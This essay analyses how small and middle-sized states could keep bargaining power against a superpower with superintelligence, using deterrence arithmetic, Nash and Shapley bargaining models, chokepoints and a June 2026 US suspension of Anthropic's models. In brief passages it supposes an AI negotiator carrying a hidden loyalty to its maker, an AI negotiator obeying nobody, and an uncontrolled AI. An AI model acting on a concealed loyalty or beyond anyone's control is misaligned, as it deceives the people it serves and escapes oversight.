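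Even that safety depends on the enemy's defences. Suppose ten of a small state's missiles survive a first strike, and the enemy fires two interceptors at each. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success and they fail independently, each missile has a 4 percent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is about a third, and few governments would risk losing a city at those odds. With four interceptors per missile, the chance falls below 2 percent. A much richer enemy could therefore neutralise a small arsenal by buying more interceptors. If AI located the small state's submarines and mobile launchers, fewer missiles would survive the first strike, and the enemy would have fewer to intercept.

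A state without nuclear weapons could try to build them, but stronger states might attack before it finished. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

An anonymous saboteur is harder to find and punish but has trouble bargaining. Before a government gives in, it needs to know that the person making the demand can carry out an attack, and every proof gives investigators more evidence. Criminals who lock a company's files can at least prove that they control them, and can unlock them after payment. A government that changed a law to satisfy an unknown hacker could not be sure that the attacks would stop or that another hacker would not make a demand. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, whom Garfinkel and Dafoe cite, suggests that as attacks grow, tracing attackers may eventually become easier than hiding from investigators.

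Terrorist groups can make threats in their own names, but then states know whom to hunt. Some groups would not bargain. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to make concessions. Groups with limited aims are easier to bargain with, but they have to control their own members and any factions that break away. They would also struggle to find a protector, because even rival states share an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists.

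### Wars that the stronger side gives up

Weak actors have sometimes beaten strong ones without threatening the strong actor's survival. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000. After the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, France sent nearly 200,000 troops and still had to withdraw in 1954. The United States later sent 500,000 troops to Vietnam and also withdrew.

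Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explains these defeats by what each side had at stake. The weaker side put the war before everything else because it was fighting for its survival, while the stronger side was in no danger at home and had to weigh the war against other things its people wanted. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up less than a quarter of one percent of the American population. The United States could have sent far more, but domestic politics prevented it.

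The weaker side therefore has to survive and keep doing damage until the stronger side no longer wants to fight. The stronger side may lose the war even if it wins battles. In Algeria, the French army destroyed the rebels' organisation in the capital, but its use of torture increased opposition to the war in France, which gave up within four years.

An army of machines would remove many of these burdens. A government would not need to conscript anyone, and few of its citizens would lose relatives. Machines that obeyed their commanders would not desert or mutiny the way some American soldiers did in Vietnam. Economic growth could also make wars more affordable, since a war that costs $100 billion a year takes 2 percent of a $5 trillion economy but 0.2 percent of a $50 trillion one.

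The public might also pay less attention. American bombing created more civilian refugees in Laos than in Vietnam, but Mack notes that it caused far less controversy because the press could not enter the battle zones.

AI could also help occupying armies fight. Mack describes an old problem for these armies. If they spread out to hold territory, they become vulnerable, but if they concentrate, they leave areas unguarded. Solving this takes many more soldiers, and sending them increases opposition at home. Cheap drones could cover a whole country without provoking that opposition and leave rebels fewer places to hide.

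Some limits on strong states would remain even if machines did the fighting, but a small country would be unwise to assume that it could outlast an army of machines. Mack argues that even in a dictatorship, members of the ruling elite disagree about whether a war is worth fighting. Portugal suppressed public opposition to its wars in Africa, but its elite was divided over them, and a coup overthrew the government in 1974. People may also object to killing foreigners even when none of their own soldiers die, though leaders who no longer depended on those people could ignore them. A rival power might supply the weaker side with machines. An occupier would also still need some cooperation from the population if it wanted their skills, but not if it wanted only minerals or land.

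### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

States might also deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, with anything from covert cyber operations to attacks on data centres. They would have reason to do so because an uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone, and a controlled one could let its owner dominate the other states. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy.

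The United States and China could most plausibly deter each other, since both can look for large AI projects and both have nuclear forces that discourage severe retaliation. A nuclear-armed middle power with skilled hackers might also be able to delay a superpower's project. A country with no secure way to retaliate could perhaps do some damage once, but the superpower could punish it so heavily that its threat would be hard to believe. Such a country might still benefit if deterrence between others keeps any superpower from seeking total dominance, because smaller states would then keep a choice of partners. But smaller states that host a superpower's data centres could become targets, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building them far from cities.

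Deterrence fails if states can't detect forbidden projects in time. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a state could easily keep a software breakthrough secret. Suppose rivals have a 60 percent chance of noticing a project and a 50 percent chance of stopping it if they do. The chance that they stop it is then 30 percent, and a government that expected the project to bring world dominance might accept that risk.

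It is also unclear which projects would justify an attack. A state could advance in steps that each seemed too small to risk a war over, or its rivals could mistake an ordinary commercial project for an attempt at dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects are problems with no purely technical solution.

Sabotage could also start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but warns of military escalation, and doubts that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. Developers could increase this danger by spreading their computing power across many sites. Destroying one of twenty equal data centres would leave 95 percent of the computing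 power, so a rival would have to attack many sites at once, perhaps in several countries. Agreed shutdown mechanisms would be safer, but rivals that rely on sabotage may not trust each other enough to agree on them.

### Making defence easier

Societies could try to make attacks less effective instead of relying on threats or surveillance. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the weapons they have to stop. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, builds a political argument on a similar idea, which he calls defensive acceleration. He favours faster progress in areas such as secure software and protection against disease, because people who can protect themselves depend less on a powerful central authority. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains make it easier to defend.

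Defensive technology could weaken the case for universal surveillance. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, a defender that finds all ten flaws in a program leaves attackers with nothing to exploit, however much AI they have. Governments and large companies could get closer to this by paying for searches of widely used software and sharing the fixes with everyone.

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* objects that technologies have no fixed tendency to favour attack or defence. Missile defences, for example, can make war more likely because a state that can stop retaliation may be more willing to strike first. The post argues that peace depends more on statecraft than on inventions, although it describes some defensive work on AI and biology as very promising.

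Strengthening defence only partway might even do harm. In the two-state model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a strong defensive advantage is best because states can keep the peace with few weapons. A strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be short and small. States do worst in between, where they need large arsenals to deter attacks and fight large wars when deterrence fails. A world that began with a strong offensive advantage could therefore get worse before it got better as defence improved. The model leaves out terrorists, who cannot build large arsenals.

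Air filters and secure software protect a hospital without giving its owner a new way to attack. They would be especially valuable to small countries, which can't match a superpower's weapons but could buy or copy the same protection. That protection would keep working even if no superpower needed anything from those countries, though it would not stop an invading army.

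## What gives a weaker party bargaining power

To get a share of what a superpower produces with superintelligence, a small country needs something the superpower wants and a believable way to withhold it. Air filters and secure software may keep the country safer, but they do not give it this leverage. Bargaining theory helps estimate what such leverage is worth. Most of the results used here date from 1950 to 1967 and come from mathematics or from reasoning about ordinary negotiations, so anything they imply about superintelligence is an inference.

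### Splitting the gain between two parties

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational parties should expect from a deal that could help both, such as trade between two states or a wage agreement between an employer and a union. The answer depends on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. When the parties can pay each other in money, each gets its outside option plus half the surplus, meaning half of what the deal adds to the two outside options:

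share = own outside option + (joint total − both outside options) / 2

Suppose a leading AI power and the only supplier of an essential part can produce 100 together and nothing apart. If they split the gain from cooperating equally, each gets 50, even if the leader's economy is a thousand times larger. If the leader then finds a way to make 80 without the supplier, the gain from cooperating falls to 20, so the leader gets 90 and the supplier gets 10. The supplier gets less because the leader needs the part less, even though the part works as well as before.

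The supplier can improve its outside option too. If it could earn 30 from another customer while the leader still had no substitute, the surplus would be 70 and the supplier would get 65. A rival superpower can therefore raise a small state's income by being willing to buy, even if it never does.

Nash assumed that the parties leave no joint gain unclaimed, that removing options they would not have chosen does not change their agreement, and that parties in identical positions do equally well. He proved that they must then choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. With 100 to share, an even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a 60–40 split gives 60 × 40 = 2,400.

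The same rule can produce an uneven split if money matters differently to the two sides. A superpower may value each unit about as much as the last, but a supplier with no other income badly needs the first few. If the supplier's satisfaction rises with the square root of its income, the rule gives the supplier 33 and the superpower 67. Savings or a second line of business would get the supplier better terms by making it less afraid of ending up with nothing.

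The economist Rasmusen explains an even split by arguing that whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, so they have less reason to be tough. That gives a weak party some protection against very one-sided deals, provided the stronger party would lose something if there were no deal.

### Two suppliers instead of one

Halving the surplus no longer works when there are more than two parties. An alternative is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects. A party's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the surplus when it joins those already present, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could arrive.

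Suppose two suppliers, A and B, make the same part, and the leader needs only one of them to produce 100.

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival adds 100 |
|---|---|
| Leader, A, B | A |
| Leader, B, A | B |
| A, leader, B | Leader |
| A, B, leader | Leader |
| B, leader, A | Leader |
| B, A, leader | Leader |

The leader adds 100 in four of the six orders, so it gets about 67 and each supplier about 17. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, found the same proportions in an imaginary glove market where one trader has a left glove, two others each have a right glove, and only pairs are worth anything. With a third supplier, each supplier would get only about 8.

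If the two suppliers bargain as one, the leader again faces a sole supplier, so the leader gets 50 and each supplier gets 25. The proportional gain from joining is larger when there are more suppliers. Ten suppliers would get less than 1 each if they bargained separately, but 5 each if they all joined.

Another solution, the core, gives competing suppliers much less. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) defines it as the set of payoffs that no group could improve on by leaving to make its own deal. Suppose the leader gets 67 and the suppliers, A and B, get 17 each. The leader and A could drop B and split B's 17. B could win the business back by accepting less than A, and A could then undercut B. The undercutting can stop only when the leader has all 100 and the suppliers have nothing.

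Serrano writes that economists usually treat the core as a prediction and the Shapley value as a standard of fairness, under which those who contribute more should get more. A supplier with a close competitor should therefore expect a payoff closer to the core's 0 than to the Shapley value's 17, unless the two can stop undercutting each other.

Shapley describes how suppliers can gain bargaining power by agreeing to withhold some of their supply. Suppose eleven suppliers each have one part, and ten data-centre owners each need one, worth 100 to them. Because there is one part too many, competition would push the price down to zero. If two suppliers withdrew, ten owners would compete for nine parts and the price would rise towards 100. The remaining suppliers could earn up to 900 between them and pay the other two for staying out. One data centre would stand idle, so suppliers and owners together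 would be 100 poorer. The scheme fails if the two suppliers take the payment and then secretly sell their parts.

Joining can even do harm. Suppose A and B make different parts and the leader needs both. Nobody can produce anything until all three have arrived, so each gets 33.

| What the suppliers make | How they bargain | Leader's share | Each supplier's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same part | Separately | 67 | 17 |
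| The same part | As one | 50 | 25 |
| Different parts, both essential | Separately | 33 | 33 |
| Different parts, both essential | As one | 50 | 25 |

Countries that sell the same thing have good reason to form a cartel, while countries that each control a different essential step may do better by negotiating separately, because each can stop production alone. This assumes that they always reach a deal, but two suppliers that both hold out for a larger share could end up with no sale.

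### A landlord and four workers

Shapley's method also shows roughly how automation affects workers' leverage. He imagines a landlord who owns a field and peasants who own only their labour. The landlord's share is the average of what the field would produce with no workers, with one, with two and so on. The table uses invented harvest figures for a field with four workers.

| Crop with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 workers | Landlord's share | Each worker's share |
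|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 0, 60, 80, 95, 100 | 67 | 8.25 |
| 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 90 | 2.5 |

In the second row, one or two workers can do most of the work, so the landlord can easily manage without the others. In the third, machines bring in 80 without any workers. The full crop is 100 in every row, but the workers' combined share falls from 50 to 33 and then to 10.

If the four workers formed a union in the second case, they would stop competing with one another and get 12.5 each instead of 8.25. In the third case a union would gain them nothing, because they would still be competing with the machines. The landlord could make 80 without them, so the surplus would be 20 and the union's half would still come to 2.5 each. This result fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument, though the Shapley value ignores votes and other kinds of influence that people have outside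 their jobs.

### The small party in the middle

A party with few resources can be powerful if two larger ones are evenly matched. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) applied Shapley's method to voting, measuring a voter's power by the chance that it provides the deciding votes when voters join a coalition in random order.

*Voting power*, an article about the American Electoral College, gives an example with three states. Alpha and Beta have 49 votes each, Gamma has 2, and a majority requires 51. Any two states can form a majority, but none can alone. Each state provides the deciding votes in two of the six orders in which the states could vote, so each has a third of the power.

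If two of Beta's votes moved to Alpha, the totals would be 51, 47 and 2. Alpha could then win alone and would have all the power, although Gamma would still have its 2 votes. Luxembourg was similarly powerless in the early European Common Market. It had 1 of 17 votes, and a decision required 12. Since every other member had an even number of votes, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

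Australia would have a swing position in Davidson's coalition, which produces more than half of world output only if every member stays. But many contests have no such threshold. If each side's chance of winning a war equalled its share of the weapons, Gamma could raise Alpha's chance only from 49 to 51 percent by switching to its side, so neither large power would give Gamma a third of the prize for its support.

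The two large parties could also settle without the small one. Suppose the winners share a prize of 100. By the Shapley value, each state can expect about 33. Alpha and Beta have good reason to try to make a lasting pact, because they would then get 50 each and Gamma would get nothing. Such a pact would be the outcome Pavel and colleagues mention, in which the great powers gain together.

Gamma's best hope is to break up the pact, for example by offering Alpha 60 and keeping 40. Beta, now facing nothing, could then offer Gamma 50, and Alpha could make an offer of its own, so Gamma's deals are no safer than anyone else's. Serrano uses this three-party game as an example of an empty core, because for any division of the prize, some pair could do better by leaving. Shapley and Shubik found the same weakness in companies with two equally large shareholders. The small shareholders in these companies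 have more power per share than the large ones, and Shapley and Shubik thought this would make the situation highly unstable.

### The power to bind oneself

Nash assumed that both sides were equally skilled and knew each other's preferences. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling examined the tactics bargainers might use. Usually there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Within that range, each side concedes only if it thinks the other will not, so a party has an advantage if the other side can see that it cannot concede.

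Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller knows about the bet, the best price she can get is $16,000.

Weak parties can sometimes bind themselves to a bargaining position more easily than strong ones. A government that cannot raise taxes may receive aid that a more capable one would not. Union leaders can stir up their members until the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted a low wage. A small state could similarly hold a referendum on its minimum terms before negotiating. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he continually saw his ideas confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

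Strong parties can bind themselves too, and often have better means of doing so. A leader that deals with hundreds of suppliers can say that a concession to one would force it to make the same concession to all. A supplier with a single customer has no comparable reputation to protect. If both sides commit to incompatible terms, neither gets a deal, and the side with smaller reserves suffers first.

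Schelling also explains that dividing a threat into a series of smaller ones can make it more believable. If a supplier threatened to end all sales after any broken promise, the leader might not believe it, because carrying out the threat might bankrupt the supplier. Cutting deliveries by 5 percent after each breach would cost the supplier little, and the first few cuts would show the leader that further breaches would bring more.

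### Four conditions of leverage

Together, these examples suggest four conditions for leverage:

1. The stronger party needs what the weaker one provides.
2. It cannot soon get the same thing elsewhere.
3. The weaker party can refuse to provide it and survive the consequences.
4. The weaker party uses its position before the first three conditions change.

Luxembourg failed the first condition because the other members never needed its vote. The supplier whose customer can make 80 without it largely fails the second. Enslaved workers in the American South met the first two but could not safely refuse to work. A company whose debts fall due in a month cannot hold out for two, so it also has trouble refusing.

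The fourth condition is less simple than it sounds, because a supplier that will lose leverage later may gain nothing by signing a long contract now. Suppose the leader and its sole supplier can together make 100 a year for ten years. Alone, the leader would make nothing in the first two years and 80 a year after that. If they bargain every year and split the surplus equally, the supplier gets 50 in each of the first two years and 10 in each of the other eight, for a total of 180. A ten-year contract signed at the start would also get it 180, because a leader that foresaw the change would expect to make 640 alone, leaving a surplus of 360 to split.

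Acting early helps if the supplier can collect the 180 at once, before anything goes wrong, or exchange it for something that keeps its value. It also helps if the leader underestimates its own future abilities. A leader that expected to need the supplier for five years instead of two would agree to pay 300. A supplier that refused to sell for the first two years, hoping for better terms, would have only 80 left to gain.

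### Replacing suppliers faster

Superintelligence would most obviously affect the second condition. A system that could quickly design substitutes would raise the value of the leader's outside option, perhaps from 0 to 80 or more. A quick substitute is what reduced the imaginary valve maker's threat from $300 million to $14 million, the cost of a week's delay.

Two things could slow this down. A part still has to be made after it is designed, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Suppliers of designs or software would therefore probably lose their leverage before suppliers with factories, mines or unusual materials. Delays might also become more expensive. If the data centre earned twenty times as much per day as before, a week's delay would cost its owner $280 million, and the valve maker would have nearly as much leverage as it started with.

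Growth can protect a supplier's income even while its share of the total collapses. Suppose the leader and the supplier can now make 1,000 together, and the leader can make 900 alone. Working together adds 100, and the supplier still gets half of that, or 50. Its share of the total has fallen from half to a twentieth, so it has lost much of its political weight but no income. If the leader could make all 1,000 alone, the supplier would get nothing.

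### Seeing through bluffs

A weaker party often gains from what the other side does not know. Suppose a part is worth 100 to the leader, which thinks the supplier's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be 10 or 30. If the leader can make only one final offer, an offer of 30 would always succeed and leave it 70. An offer of 10 would succeed only half the time, for an average gain of 45. The leader should therefore offer 30, and a supplier that would have accepted 10 gains an extra 20. If AI let the leader work out that supplier's minimum from its accounts, messages and past behaviour, the leader would offer 10 and the supplier would lose the extra 20.

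Better prediction would threaten a party much less if it was not bluffing. Schelling points out that it is easier to prove something true than something false. If a country's law prevented its ministers from selling for less than 50, a leader good at detecting lies would believe the ministers sooner. Small states might therefore gain by replacing secret minimum prices with public commitments that others can check.

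But a superintelligent negotiator could try to undo the commitment. The house seller in Schelling's example could pay the third person to cancel the bet. Schelling also describes negotiators who persuade opponents that a concession would not really break their earlier promises. An AI system that had read all of a small state's laws and treaties would be good at finding such arguments. To hold, a commitment would have to be simple, and the people able to release the state from it would have to be numerous or hard to reach.

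### Cheaper coordination

Ten suppliers that want to act as one have to agree on prices, divide the income and watch one another for secret sales. AI could do much of this work cheaply. Small parties that make the same thing could then move from getting almost nothing, as they do when they compete, towards the half that a cartel would get.

The two large powers could use the same tools. They need only one agreement instead of many, and they can already talk to each other, but they don't trust each other. AI that helped each check the other's behaviour could make a lasting pact easier. If they made one, a small state that could side with either would lose what it had gained from their rivalry. Easier coordination therefore probably helps makers of similar goods most, and threatens states whose bargaining power comes mainly from the great powers' inability to agree.

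A leader could also use AI to break up a cartel by secretly making each of the ten suppliers a different offer and finding the one most likely to defect. Suppliers could protect themselves by publishing all their contracts or selling only through a joint office.

### Unequal skill at negotiation

Nash's even split depends on both sides being equally skilled negotiators. If the leader's AI negotiates much better, the leader might get 80 percent of the surplus instead of half. The table shows how this would affect a supplier that makes 100 together with a leader that has no substitute for that supplier.

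| Supplier's outside option | Its share with equal skill | Its share if the leader takes 80% of the surplus | Its share if the leader takes all of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 65 | 44 | 30 |

Negotiating skill affects only how the parties divide the surplus from a deal. No negotiator can talk a supplier that understands its alternatives into accepting less than it would get by leaving. A small state choosing between paying for better negotiators and finding another buyer should usually look for the buyer first. Persuasion could do more damage if it misled the supplier about its alternatives, for example by convincing it that a rival customer was about to withdraw. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI persuasion offer little reassurance here, because those doubts do not extend to superintelligence.

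The weaker side could also use AI to negotiate. If the leader's best models were only slightly better than open-weight ones, a negotiator based on an open-weight model might be nearly as good as the leader's. Renting a better one from the leader's companies would be risky, because it might have a hidden loyalty to them. An AI negotiator that obeyed nobody could also make a deal that served neither side.

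Greater intelligence may not win every negotiation. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is, and that a person who cannot receive messages cannot be talked out of a position. A small state negotiating with the leading AI power could therefore announce one offer, give its representative no power to change it, and refuse to discuss it further. That would remove most of the leading power's advantage in argument. But the small state could not then correct a mistake. If it had asked for slightly more than the leading power could give, both would lose the deal.

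### When the stronger side can use force

In Nash's 1950 model, neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. Superpowers can do so through sanctions, blackmail, sabotage, invasion and other means. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to cases where the parties can make threats, which change what each side expects if they fail to agree.

Suppose again that the leader and the supplier can make 100 together and nothing apart, but that the leader would punish a refusal, which would cost the supplier 40 and the leader 10. Their outside options are then −40 and −10, so an agreement is worth 150 more than a breakdown. If they split that gain equally, each gets 75 more than its outside option, which leaves the supplier with 35 and the leader with 65. The supplier gets 15 less than it would without the threat, even though the leader never carries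 it out.

The threat works only if the supplier believes it. Once the supplier has refused, the leader would lose 10 by punishing it and gain nothing directly. But a leader that deals with many suppliers might punish one to frighten the others, while a small supplier would have less to gain from making an example of anyone. The supplier could try to make punishment more harmful to the leader. If the leader would also lose 40, perhaps because allies retaliated, the outside options would be equal and the split would return to 50–50.

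The leader might instead seize the supplier's factory. If it could run the factory and make 80, seizure would affect the bargain the same way finding a substitute does, and the supplier would get 10 for cooperating. If the factory made only 20 without its engineers, the supplier would get 40. Knowledge and willing cooperation therefore protect a small party better than buildings do, until the leader's AI can learn to run the factory without the engineers.

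Force also undermines the results for larger groups. Serrano's basic model of cooperative games assumes that outsiders cannot stop a coalition from getting what its members can produce together, but a superpower could threaten to punish any supplier that joined a cartel, or offer protection to the first one that left. Ten small countries might still resist if punishing all of them at once cost the superpower more than paying them, but each would have to trust the others not to give in first.

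These calculations also assume that the parties keep their agreements. Courts usually enforce a contract between two companies, and Schelling counts the "right" to be sued as an advantage, because without it nobody would lend to a company or rely on its promises. But no court can force a superpower to pay. If the supplier thought there was only a 60 percent chance of receiving its 50, the promise would be worth 30. Schelling suggests dividing a large exchange into many small ones, so that neither side risks much at once and each has a reason to keep the other's trust. The supplier could ship each month's parts only after receiving payment for the previous month's. The leader would then have a reason to pay as long as it needed more parts, but no reason to pay for the final delivery.

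## Options for small and middle-sized states

Most countries can use the strongest AI only as long as a superpower lets its companies sell it to them. In June 2026, the United States briefly stopped some of those sales. That episode and the diplomacy of the following months are the best evidence of what weaker states can do. The rest is mostly proposals that no government has tried.

### The access cut of June 2026

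Around the beginning of June, Anthropic offered Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On June 12 the US government sent the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including Anthropic employees, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a more limited version for the public. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* reports that the company could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

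The government's letter did not explain its security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a way round Fable's safeguards, but the demonstration it reviewed showed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. In late June the government let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls entirely by June 30, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. Winter-Levy and colleagues write that in June the government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, and later removed that restriction.

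Foreign governments seem to have had no part in these decisions. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that Washington acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest tool it had at short notice. In his view, the allies' loss was a side effect that officials had not seriously considered. The reported reason for ending the ban was also domestic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic he was lifting it after the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

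The order did limited harm, because foreign customers lost the newest models for less than three weeks and could still use Anthropic's older ones. It was also awkward for Washington, since the National Security Agency reportedly lost Mythos too. A future order might do less harm to the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. Once they have such controls, the government could cut off foreigners without interrupting Americans' access.

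### Carnegie's four worlds

Winter-Levy and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in October, think a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the best AI improves and how large the frontier premium is. These two variables produce four possible worlds, which they call Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. American security agencies push to limit who can use the best systems, allies lobby for at least partial access, and countries divide into those with advanced AI and those without. A middle power's best bet may then be a place in the AI supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut it off.

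The first row of the table gives that advice. The other rows are inferences from the two variables and do not come from Carnegie.

| Progress | Frontier premium | What would help a middle power most |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Control of something the leader needs, which it can trade for access |
| Fast | Small | Quick adoption, because good AI is cheap and competitors will use it too |
| Slow | Large | A dependable supply agreement, and time to develop alternatives |
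| Slow | Small | Steady adoption wherever AI pays for itself |

The variables are not independent. For example, if progress comes mainly from using more compute, the country with the most compute may improve quickly and pull ahead. The combination may also change, so a government has to choose before it knows which one it will face.

In a made-up example, a chokepoint is worth 50 to the country if the premium turns out large and 10 if it turns out small, while a national adoption programme is worth 5 and 40 respectively. If the government can afford only one, it should choose the chokepoint when it thinks a large premium is more than 40 percent likely. Winter-Levy and colleagues similarly favour chokepoints because they think supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. They also advise governments to keep several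 options open, but not to wait for certainty. Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

### Davidson's bargain with the United States

Tom Davidson's plan for middle powers, published by Forethought, combines most of these options into one bargain. He thinks the United States needs its allies because it is unclear whether the United States or China will build superintelligence first, or which would win the industrial race that followed. He proposes that these allies, mainly Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, help the United States and insist in return on being able to buy frontier AI and other new technology, including military technology.

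In the first stage of the plan, these countries would keep as much economic and military leverage as they could during an intelligence explosion. (A second stage would try to bind the superintelligence itself.) They would demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. AI companies have their own reason to support this, since more customers mean higher prices. Davidson admits it is hard to see what a country like Britain could do if Washington refused anyway, so the plan depends on how much each source of leverage is worth.

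### Holding a chokepoint

Many economic networks have a few hubs that nearly everyone uses. A state with legal power over a hub can spy on its users or shut them out. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" for this use of networks. In 2012, for example, the Belgian-based payments network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, and those banks lost their normal way of dealing with foreign banks. The June order worked the same way, with American AI companies as the hub.

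Several middle powers have hubs of their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Japan supplies chipmaking equipment and materials, and South Korea dominates advanced memory, as The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* points out.

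How quickly a refusal to supply would hurt depends on where in the supply chain it occurs. Suppose a leader in AI buys all its AI chips from Taiwan and doubles its stock every year. If Taiwan stopped deliveries for a year, the leader would end up with half the chips it had planned. If the Netherlands stopped delivering lithography machines for a year, existing factories would keep making chips, and the leader would hardly notice until later. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, could hurt the leader sooner by refusing to service those already in use. An intelligence explosion lasting only a few months could be over before an embargo on new machines had any effect.

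The United States can resist this kind of pressure. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, which gives the US government some legal control over their export. It has already used its influence to keep the most advanced machines out of China, so this chokepoint has so far served American policy at least as much as Dutch policy. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, and each one that opens makes Taiwan a little easier to replace as a supplier. Taiwan also depends on American weapons for its defence, so it would struggle to refuse to sell chips to the United States for long. In advanced memory, the United States has a producer of its own, Micron.

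Leicht argues in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that ordinary economic ties are enough to secure access to foreign AI models while AI remains mainly a civilian technology, because both sides gain from trade. These ties may no longer be enough if governments start to treat AI as a matter of national security. A president who believed that a model could decide a war might accept large commercial losses to keep it from foreigners.

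Countries without a chip industry could refine minerals that the chip supply chain needs. The Standard cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of around 70 percent. A country that refined gallium or rare earths could offer the United States and its allies an alternative to China, which would give it more leverage than exporting ore. This position would probably cost less to gain than one like ASML's, but it would also be easier to lose, because a refinery is probably much easier to build than a rival to ASML.

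### Data centres and shares

Countries that don't produce anything scarce can still offer land, electricity and building permits. Davidson suggests that they host secure data centres for leading AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models. Computing power abroad would also strengthen the companies' position in disputes with their own government, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

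The June order exposes a weakness in this idea. The order applied based on who was using the model, not where the chips were, so Germans would have been refused access even to a model running in a German data centre. A host country could respond by cutting off the electricity or seizing the building. If it hosted a tenth of a company's chips, the company would lose a tenth of its computing power, and the host could use the seized chips to run open-weight models. But the host would not get the company's best model unless it also obtained the parameters, and it would probably never host another data centre.

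Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, describes the trade-off in aligning with a superpower. A country gets the most advanced technology without paying to develop it, which may be the most rational choice for a state with serious security threats and little technical capacity. But the country has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and it may have to adopt the superpower's standards, regulations and values.

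In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra argues that Europe would get a bad deal from proposals to attract American data centres with permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks. She expects closer integration with American laboratories to leave Europe more captive, and she rejects the premise that all value depends on frontier models. The dispute depends largely on the size of the frontier premium. If it stays small, European governments would be paying for access to models that free ones could nearly match.

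Davidson also suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions in the leading AI companies once they go public, again in return for access. Shares would not have restored Mythos in June, because shareholders cannot make a company break American law, but they might be more useful later. If a country of five million people bought 5 percent of a company for $50 billion, and the company's value then rose from $1 trillion to $50 trillion, the stake would be worth $500,000 per inhabitant. The country would have that wealth even if nobody needed its workers or products any more.

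It would, however, depend on the United States continuing to respect foreign owners' property. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A small state that stayed on good terms with Washington would be less likely to lose its shares, but it could hardly use them to resist American demands.

### Adopting AI quickly

Many advisers tell middle powers to focus on using AI rather than worrying about who builds it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* argues that these countries have working economies and bureaucracies to transform, and don't need to win the race to build AI, which was always beyond them. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends practical uses in countries like Britain and Canada, such as automating farm work, building ships more efficiently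 and personalising health care.

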